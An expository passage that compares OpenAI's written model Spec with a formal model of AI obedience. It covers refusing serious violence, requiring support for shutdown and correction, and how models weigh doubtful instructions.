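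In other cases, the developers' rules require less obedience than the formal advice. For example, OpenAI's models must refuse to help with serious violence, however clearly the user wants it. Milli and colleagues' model counts only one person's preferences, so a robot never has a reason to refuse an order that really is best for that person. Orders to stop are another exception, because the new Spec requires models to support shutdown and correction. Some researchers have proposed similar fixed rules for stop orders.

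The written rules are also less precise than the formal approach about doubtful instructions. In the formal approach, the right response depends on how likely the instruction is to be mistaken and on the stakes, as it did with the traveller's ticket. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave a model reasons to ask, warn or comply, but left it to estimate how likely a mistake was and how much it would matter.
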